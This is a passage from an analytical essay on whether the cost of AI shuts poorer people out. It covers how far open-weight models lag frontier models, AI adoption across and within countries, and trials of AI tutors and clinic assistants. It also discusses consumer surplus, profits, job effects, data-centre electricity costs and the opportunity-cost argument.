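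Premise 2 is false for ordinary questions, because in most countries anyone with a phone and an internet connection can ask a good model. A narrower version holds for long jobs on the strongest models. Free users can't use Fable or Astra. A $20 monthly subscription includes a small amount of Astra use, but that is a quarter of the average Ugandan's income. People on that income are shut out by the monthly fee, which is about 1/37,000 of the price of the servers that run Kimi K3.

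## How long frontier ability takes to reach cheap models and home computers

Free users may get a model as good as today's Fable or Astra within months. Capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a cheaper or open-weight model matching it. If the lag is short, people who can't afford frontier models only have to wait, which weakens the argument that high costs exclude them from the benefits.

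### Measuring the lag

The basic way to measure the delay is to pick a test score and count the time between when a frontier model first reached it and when a cheap or open model first did. A single test can give an odd result, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. In the data from 1 September 2026, Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5.

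Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3. GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, fell just short of that level at 156.2. The first model above it was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March and scored 158.6. K3's lag was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months. The same subtraction works for a free model and for one that fits on a gaming card:

| Model | Score | Released | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
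|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 157.3 | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (free in ChatGPT) | 156.2 | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 5.1 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (fits on one card) | 145.0 | 14 April 2026 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 11.9 months |

In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited chats with Luna, which was about as capable as the best models in February. Free chats may use a lower reasoning setting than the tests did, so this comparison may overstate the ability free users get.

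These lags are less precise than they look. Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. A score at the bottom of that range would mean K3 was 7.1 months behind the frontier, and a score at the top would mean 2.8 months.

### Epoch's averages

The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Epoch AI therefore averaged the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or eight points on its index. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months and about seven points. The increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months.

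The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model's main score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The eight-point gap fits the longer figure better. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

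Home computers are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with open models small enough to run on the best gaming card of the time, up to about 40 billion weights. It drew a trend line through the best scores in each group and measured the time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

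Epoch's list of its work, *Open-weight models*, includes no update of that study. The Qwen model in the table suggests a lag of about a year in spring 2026, at the long end of the old range. However, this is only one model, and the measure is different.

### Why estimates for the same model differ

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then probably the strongest open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. Several groups have compared it with earlier closed models. yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis' index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model more broadly for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also quotes Z.ai's own claim about the model.

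| Who measured it, and on what | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, standard coding tests | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis' index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, its index | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

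Some of the spread probably comes from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 36 points behind on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. PortBench may also test a harder kind of work, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

The same thing happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It was about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind by CAISI's estimate (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests published on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

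The estimate from private tests could be too high. Private testers often run Chinese models on outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI has also had access to part of one private test, which may have raised its results. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented machines that it controlled, checked the set-up against one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found a lag of eight months.

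Open models also tend to do worse on long tasks. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the two institutes' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5. That difference is much larger than K3's three-point deficit on Artificial Analysis' index in July would suggest.

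Staff at the research firm SemiAnalysis had a similar experience with everyday work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still prefer Fable. They attribute this mostly to the limits of benchmarks and partly to the software around Fable.

Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, after the period Epoch's data covers. By then, K3 was at a level of ability that the frontier had passed eight months earlier. The best newer evidence covers narrow fields. In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity, was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. In September, it estimated that open models were about 7 months behind at working out how to assemble furniture from photos. Small open models are much further behind. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Inkling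 2 Mini, released in November, a score of 20, while Fable 5.1 scored 53 in October.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All these lags are counted from the day a frontier model goes on sale, but its developer has it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable at most 114 days after it finished training Mythos, a related but more restricted model. If OpenAI took that long to release GPT-5.4 Pro after training it, the company had K3's level of ability about eight months before Moonshot offered it to the public.

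Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before releasing it, so the companies themselves may be closer together than that. An unreleased model makes no difference to most users, but it matters to those who compete with the developer or with the customers who get early access.

### When an older model is good enough

A lag matters only if the newer model can do something useful that the older one can't. CAISI tested models on three sets of advanced high-school maths problems. GLM-5.2 solved 95 to 99% and the leading American models solved 95 to 100%, a difference that a student would hardly notice.

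In a comment on *How far behind are open models*, a programmer with access to Claude Opus 4.6 says they sometimes choose the weaker Qwen3.6 27B instead. They say it automates the boring parts but needs close supervision, which helps them keep understanding the code. This is one experienced programmer's preference, and a beginner might miss the smaller model's mistakes.

### "Everyone gets it a few months later"

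A common reply to worries about access is that everyone gets the same ability a few months later. That reply is adequate only if the lag stays short, the cheap version is usable, and the benefit does not depend on being ahead of others.

Large open models have lagged the frontier by less than a year since early 2025 on all the measures above, but studies disagree on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new era of AI, open models catch up in half the time they took in the one before. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which the firm treats as the first reliable agent. But this trend is based on only three eras, and each time the frontier had advanced further before open models caught up. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has been growing since January 2025.

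The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep giving away their best models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3. Epoch was testing it as an open-weight model by October, so this delay was short, but future delays might be longer.

Most people can use K3 only through a hosting provider. Those who need to keep their work on their own machine have to wait for small models, which take longer to reach the same ability.

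A positional benefit depends on the difference between one person's AI and a rival's. If both sides' models improve at the same rate, that difference is:

gap in ability = progress per year × lag in years

If frontier models improve by 14 points a year and cheaper models lag them by four months, the gap is about 4.7 points. Each year, someone using the cheaper model gains 14 points but stays 4.7 points behind someone using the frontier model.

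A student learning algebra loses almost nothing by waiting for frontier abilities to reach cheap models, because cheap models can already do algebra and algebra doesn't change. A model that can solve every problem may still be a poor teacher, but that is equally true of expensive models. If the student is competing for a limited number of university places, part of the benefit comes from doing better than other applicants. Even then, a classmate with a better model gains little if both models can already do all the algebra.

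A tenant facing a landlord's lawyer can't wait for better models to get cheaper, because the hearing has a date. The tenant has to use whatever is available that week, and free ChatGPT is now good enough to explain most of a lease. If the landlord missed a legal deadline, the tenant only needs a model that can spot the mistake, and the lawyer's better model can't undo it. If the case depends on who argues better, the benefit comes from having a better model than the other side, so the lawyer's newer model helps the landlord. But the lawyer's legal training is probably a bigger advantage than a few months of AI progress.

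**A small firm defending against hackers** is in a different position, because hackers also get the models that reach everyone else. Closed models come with monitoring and safeguards, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A longer lag helps a firm that can use the newest closed models to find its own weaknesses, but one that relies on free models gets no head start and may face attackers who have obtained something newer.

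K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the attacker started with access to it, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would do against a well-run company. But a criminal can try many badly protected firms, and AISI estimates that a full-length run costs only about $46 with GLM-5.2.

Better AI doesn't always help defenders. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A small firm can't protect itself by updating until Mozilla, Firefox's developer, ships the fix.

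Open models can also help with defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A small firm without security staff is more like the hospital than like Hugging Face.

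### When progress speeds up

The same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At the current rate, it means a gap of 4.7 points.

Hacking ability shows the same effect on a scale that is easier to picture. Lyptus Research measures how long a task would take a human expert and finds the longest tasks that models can usually complete. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. Open models are about 5.7 months behind. The ratio between the two is:

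frontier task length ÷ open-model task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If other models lag the frontier by 5.7 months, frontier models can handle tasks 1.5 times as long as those models can when the manageable task length doubles every 9.8 months, and twice as long when it doubles every 5.7 months. If the doubling time fell to three months, they could handle tasks 3.7 times as long.

In early 2026 the best models could do tasks of about three hours, which puts open models at about an hour and a half. After two more doublings, the figures would be twelve hours and six. People using open models could then do tasks four times as long as before, but the gap between open models and the frontier would have grown from an hour and a half to six hours.

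The token budget for each task can matter more than the lag. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could do rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the current doubling time, a gain of that size would otherwise take about ten months. A criminal group or law firm that can pay for five times as many tokens may therefore have a bigger advantage than one that gets each new model six months early.

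## Who uses AI and who gains from it

Most people with a phone can use a good model cheaply or for free, and better ones usually reach them within a year. This access does little for people who don't use the models or get nothing out of them. Premise 3 of the exclusion argument is a different claim, that people who cannot use the strongest models do not gain from them. Judging either claim requires distinguishing between people who use AI, people who are better off because of it, and people who make money from it. For example, a student can use a chatbot every day and learn less than before, while the company that made the chips profits whether or not the student learns.

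### Use across countries

Microsoft regularly estimates how many people use generative AI, meaning tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company adjusts anonymised records of activity on its own products for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. It uses these to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period.

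The latest estimates cover April to June 2026. The estimates for the United States and South Korea come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and the rest come from a Thai report by the news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

| Place | Share who used AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| United Kingdom | 43.7% |
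| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Global North (richer countries) | 28.8% |
| World | 18.8% |
| Global South (poorer countries) | 16.2% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

Richer countries use AI more on average, but income doesn't predict well how they rank among themselves. The United States, home of the best-known AI companies, ranks 21st. In the first quarter it was slightly behind Hungary, where incomes are much lower.

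Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South as widening, and it grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But the rate of use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the Northern rate has stayed at roughly 1.75 times the Southern one. Most people live in the Global South, and the averages imply that about two thirds of AI users do too.

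These are rough estimates. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) uses regional averages for some countries that lack enough data, and describes the figures for Russia, Iran and parts of China as especially uncertain. The measure also sets no minimum for time spent using AI, so someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

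### How much of the gap is price

Microsoft's report for the first quarter puts AI use next to some of the things people need before they can use it.

| Share of the population | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Has internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, if the same share of people had been online in the South as in the North, and the proportion of Southern internet users who used AI had not changed, the Southern rate would have been 21.1% instead of 15.4%. That would have closed almost half of the 12.1-point gap. Matching the North's digital skills as well would have raised the rate to 22.4%. The remaining 5.1 points come from everything else, including price, language and the kind of work people do.

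The calculation probably overstates the effect of internet access. Microsoft uses internet access to estimate how many people use AI, so part of the correlation between the two comes from the method. People who are offline may also have less use for a chatbot than people who are online.

The price of AI can't explain much of what remains, because Microsoft's measure counts people who use free chatbots. The price of phones does affect who gets online. Many people who are offline can't afford one, and in Uganda a phone costs most of a month's average income. The price of AI also affects what people can do with it, but the measure doesn't capture that.

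Language seems to matter more than subscription prices. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for models to learn from, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Japan and South Korea offer better evidence because both were already rich and well connected. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea, and Microsoft attributes much of the increase to better models in the local languages. On a general-knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o reduced the gap to 9 points.

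Other companies report a close link between AI use and national income. *AI也有貧富差距？* (邱, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Google study in which AI use per person rises with GDP per person. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 from data on the use of its Claude models, although *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes that the data support it. Even a strong link wouldn't show whether price causes the difference, because countries with higher incomes also have more office jobs, better internet connections and more people who read English, and any of these could raise AI use.

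### Use within one country

Differences within a country are easier to interpret because everyone faces the same prices and most people speak the same language. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that 32.9% of people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 21.7% in counties around small cities and 16.2% in rural ones. The rural rate matches the Global South average.

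Many of these counties have few residents, so Microsoft has little data on them. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to fill the gaps with information from neighbouring counties. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one county.

A free chatbot costs the same in rural Iowa as in Chicago, so price can't explain the gap in use between rural and urban areas. Age is part of the explanation. Counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 have a usage rate of 28.6%, compared with 20.3% in other counties, and the rates in some counties with college towns are comparable to the highest in the world. Trust may be another part. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reports that more than half of urban Americans think AI is likely to act in the public interest, compared with less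 than 40% of rural ones. But using AI may also lead people to trust it. Anthropic found that the mix of occupations helps explain why some states use Claude more than others.

Americans with higher incomes and more education also know more about AI and use it more often. InternetUA's *Багаті забирають більше від ШІ* (2026) describes a study, led by a professor at Hong Kong Baptist University, that found this pattern in a Pew Research Center survey of 10,087 adults. Education was a stronger predictor than income, which would probably have mattered more if the price of AI were the main obstacle.

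The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026) says evidence is mounting that AI helps the richest people and cities pull further ahead. The figures on use are consistent with that claim but can't establish it, because they don't measure what anyone gained.

How often people use AI varies even more than whether they use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily, so about seven in ten of these users use it less than once a day. Large companies are moving faster. Tech Policy Press cites a Microsoft estimate that 80% of the 500 largest American companies use AI agents, which is a bigger commitment than an employee asking a chatbot for help every few weeks.

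### Three trials of AI tutors

In a randomised trial of AI, researchers choose at random who gets it, then compare those people with the rest. Three papers reported such trials of AI tutors in 2026: Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, *One Click Away* by Oreopoulos and Low, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* by Liu and colleagues.

| Place | What students got | Result |
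|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons for eight weeks | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without one |
| A US university, 30 instructors | A tutor built into their course | Final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower |

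A standard deviation measures how spread out the students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th.

Google DeepMind estimates that students in Sierra Leone gained more than a year of typical progress in eight weeks. That is impressive, although it also means that students there normally gain less than 0.26 standard deviations in a year. The result is good evidence that people in a very poor country can benefit from a model running on someone else's machines. But the stronger students gained most, so the tutor widened the gap within the class. Google was also testing its own product, and teachers led the lessons, so schools that only hand out accounts shouldn't expect the same result.

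Something close to that happened in Tennessee, where students seldom used the tutor. The trial therefore shows how little can change when a school offers an AI tutor and leaves students to decide whether to use it, but not how much a student would learn by using it regularly.

The university result is the most worrying because students with access to an AI tutor apparently got lower grades, a problem that cutting prices would not fix. Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course, so differences between subjects can't explain the result. Students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but there are other possible explanations. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could also have a large effect on the average.

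### Clinics and small businesses in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested an AI assistant at Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes during each visit and showed a yellow or red warning when it found a possible mistake. The clinician then decided how to respond.

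The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The effect on patients' health is less clear. When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. Most people who visit a clinic with a minor illness recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. OpenAI also helped run the study. Still, getting fewer wrong treatments is a benefit in itself, and patients didn't need to know what GPT-4o was to receive it.

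The results were more uneven when AI gave people advice directly. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, it had no clear effect on revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

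Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. A chatbot can list ten ways to improve a food stall, but the owner has to work out which would bring in customers and which would waste a month's savings.

AI doesn't always favour people who are already doing well. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The company introduced the tool gradually rather than at random, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than a randomised trial.

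The two kinds of task probably explain much of the difference. A support worker can send a good suggested reply almost unchanged, and learns from it what experienced colleagues would have written. The business owners had to rely on their own judgement. Legal problems can fall into either group. Tech Policy Press describes a study by Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over answers by fellow professors 75% of the time. A good answer may be enough for a tenant with a question about a lease, but not for one who has to argue in court.

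### What people would want for giving it up

Each of these trials measures only one kind of benefit, such as a test score or a month's profit. Consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay, is a broader measure. It includes the value of free services, which economic statistics mostly miss.

Economists can estimate how much people value generative AI by offering them money to go without it. They might ask some people whether they would give it up for a month in return for $10, and ask others the same question about $50 or $200. The share who refuse each offer is the basis for the estimate. Researchers can encourage honest answers by holding some participants to their choice and paying those who agreed to give up the tool.

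Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, used this approach in the United States. They put the average value at $98 a month for each of about 82 million adult users:

$98 × 12 months × 82 million users ≈ $96 billion a year

Their unrounded total for 2024 is $97 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a figure of $172 billion a year by early 2026 and reports that the value to the median user tripled in a year.

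The median matters because a few enthusiasts can pull up an average. Suppose five people would want $5, $10, $25, $60 and $400 to give up AI for a month. The average is $100, but the median is $25. Since the median tripled while the national total rose by less than 80%, the value has probably spread from heavy users towards ordinary ones, although the two figures cover slightly different periods.

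The most basic weakness of these estimates is that people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. They may also misjudge what a tool does for them. For example, some students at the US university would probably have wanted money to give up the tutor even though it was lowering their grades.

A gain that depends on staying ahead of others causes a different problem. An applicant may want $100 to stop using AI because every other applicant has it, but might lose nothing if all of them stopped. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found this pattern with social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. An estimate based on the $59 would count TikTok as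 a large benefit, while the $28 suggests that many students would rather it didn't exist. AI isn't necessarily as bad, since translating a letter with it doesn't make anyone else worse off, but the same pattern may apply to job applications and college essays.

Money is also a bad measure of how much something matters to poor people. Someone living on $80 a month can't name as high a price for a chatbot as an American professional can, even if it is the only source of medical advice in their village. The surveys also leave out people who gain or lose from AI without using it.

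### Who makes the money

Collis and Brynjolfsson compare their $97 billion with about $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in 2024. If those figures are right, AI companies received about 7% of the combined total and users kept the rest. That would be normal for a new technology. Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators in the United States kept only 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century.

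The $7 billion figure is now far too low. ChatGPT subscriptions alone may bring in about $12 billion a year, and businesses pay AI companies much more on top of that. Despite this revenue, OpenAI still spends more cash than it takes in.

Chip makers have done much better. Nvidia earned about $120 billion in profit on $216 billion in revenue in the financial year ending January 2026, with most of the revenue coming from data centres. The profit comes largely from cloud and AI companies that are spending more on AI than their customers pay them for it so far. They cover the gap with money from investors or from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. Nvidia's profit therefore isn't a share of the $172 billion, which in any case covers only American consumers.

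Profit from AI is much more concentrated than use. About a billion people use chatbots, while the profits go to shareholders. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold, though pension funds spread some of the gains more widely.

### When cheap AI can leave a country worse off

AI can also save businesses a lot of money without making the country as a whole richer. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of a country that imports its AI from a foreign monopolist. Most countries import their best-known AI tools, but from several competing companies.

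In the model, businesses that adopt AI need fewer workers. The people who lose their jobs look for work in other sectors, and the added competition for jobs lowers wages there. If AI is cheap, the businesses that adopt it lower their prices, which makes up for some of the lost wages. But a monopolist selling AI has a reason to set its fees just below the point at which businesses would go back to hiring people. Businesses then still replace their workers but have hardly any savings to pass on to customers.

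Athey and Scott Morton describe a possible "double harm" to displaced workers, who can lose once when AI gets cheap enough to replace them and again when its price goes up. This differs from the usual expectation that a higher price for a machine protects the workers who compete with it.

The monopolist can charge for each use of AI, which raises the cost of every item a business sells, or charge a flat fee for access. A flat fee reduces the number of businesses that can survive. In the model, the sales a business needs to break even are:

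sales needed = m ÷ (m − 1) × (local licence fee + AI access fee)

Here m is the price of an item divided by the cost of making one more. If businesses sell at 25% above that cost, m is 1.25 and the multiplier is 5. For each extra $1,000 in access fees, a business then has to sell $5,000 more a year to stay open. If customers spend a fixed amount in total, they can support fewer businesses, so they also have less choice. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the monopolist raises the other.

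This is a theoretical model, and the harm it predicts depends partly on how easily other sectors can absorb the displaced workers. It also assumes a monopoly, but the price war of 2026 and the open-weight models that anyone can host make one look unlikely for now. Competition would not remove the first harm, however, because workers can also lose their jobs to cheap AI.

### Weather forecasts for people who own no AI

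People can benefit from AI without using it themselves, for example through weather forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), three-day forecasts from a Google DeepMind model are now on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the centre ranks the model among its best tools. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that up to 6 September the model predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It predicted the storms' strength about as well as the centre did.

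Human forecasters combine the model's output with other evidence and publish the forecast for free. The forecast reaches people through television, radio and local officials, so a retired person who has never used a chatbot gets the same warning as a DeepMind engineer. The extra day most helps people who can act on it. A family with a car and relatives inland can leave early, while a family with neither may need the government to send a bus.

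In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would reach them, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts came by text message, which even a basic phone can receive, and combined AI models from Google and the European weather centre with historical rainfall records. A farmer who plants before the rains are properly under way can lose the seed, and one who waits too long loses part of the growing season.

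An earlier trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana provides evidence that such messages change what farmers do. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) offered farmers in some of the villages a long-range forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that it would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on things like seed and fertiliser. The forecast didn't use today's AI models, so the trial supports sending forecasts to farmers in general rather than any particular system.

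Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands. A defender of the exclusion argument could fairly set aside the weather models, which are specialised programs that cost little to run, because the argument is about huge language models. But the patients in Nairobi had fewer treatment errors because their clinicians used a large hosted model. Non-users' gains depend on someone else choosing to use AI on their behalf, such as a clinic, a ministry or a supplier facing enough competition to pass on its savings.

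### Losing a job to AI

People can also lose because of AI they never use. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare employment in jobs that AI can do much of, such as programming and customer service, with employment in other jobs. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

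The comparison accounts for troubles that affected whole companies, but it can't rule out every other cause. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates hurt them badly afterwards. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used Danish records to compare workers in occupations that had taken up chatbots with similar workers who hadn't. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average change of more than about 2%. Both studies' data predate the strong coding agents of 2026.

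Growth in total employment can hide losses for some workers, as it does in software. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, and that in March 2026 it was about 4% higher than a year before. Cheaper software may lead companies to order more of it, which would create work for developers. Yet in the ADP records, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022 by July 2025. These figures can both be right if companies are hiring experienced developers and fewer beginners. A graduate who can't find a first job may well be an expert user of AI, but doesn't benefit from the higher total.

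### Paying for data centres through the electricity bill

Electricity bills spread the costs more widely. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available at times of high demand, and customers pay for those promises through their bills. PJM's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for the year starting in June 2025.

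That comes to about $140 for each person in the region. Households don't pay all of it directly, because shops, factories and the data centres themselves also buy electricity, but businesses may pass on some of their share in higher prices. Not every data centre runs AI. Still, a two-person household that paid its full $280 share would spend more than the $240 annual price of ChatGPT Plus, even if neither person used a chatbot.

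More demand doesn't always raise bills. Power lines cost about the same to maintain however much electricity they carry, so a new customer can lower everyone else's share of that cost. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that from 2019 to 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. This depends on the grid having spare capacity. In PJM, demand from data centres was growing faster than companies could build power plants, so the auction price rose sharply and existing plants collected most of the extra money.

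## Whether money spent on AI computing would do more good elsewhere

A household that pays for data centres through its electricity bill can see that cost. Opportunity costs are harder to see because they are things that never happened. If a town can afford either a swimming pool or a clinic and builds the pool, the opportunity cost is the clinic, however good the pool is.

The opportunity-cost argument treats AI computing like the pool. It has four premises:

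1. The sums spent on AI computing are very large.
2. They could go to other problems instead.
3. They would do more good there.
4. The world would lose less from having less AI than it would gain from the other spending.

### Critics and defenders

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made an early version of the argument that money spent on AI computing would do more good elsewhere. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They also doubted that the results justified the cost. In one study they cite, raising a machine-translation score by 0.1 points cost an extra $150,000 in computing.

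Their complaint about who benefits is weaker now that about two thirds of AI users live in poorer countries, but their complaint about who pays still applies. *Position* (2026), which extends their argument to communities whose languages have little digital text, adds that the usual cost figures leave out the people who wrote the training data, mostly without pay. At conservative wages, that writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. This complaint is about fairness rather than opportunity cost, because nobody can redirect work that is already done.

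In *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, the British writer Blakeley (2026) says big technology companies have spent $1 trillion since the AI boom began and could have spent it on renewable energy, new drugs or housing. Blakeley argues that markets don't necessarily send money where it is most useful, because a few giant companies can afford years of losses while they build a monopoly, as Amazon did. These companies therefore invest where their owners expect to gain wealth and power, which may not be where society needs the money.

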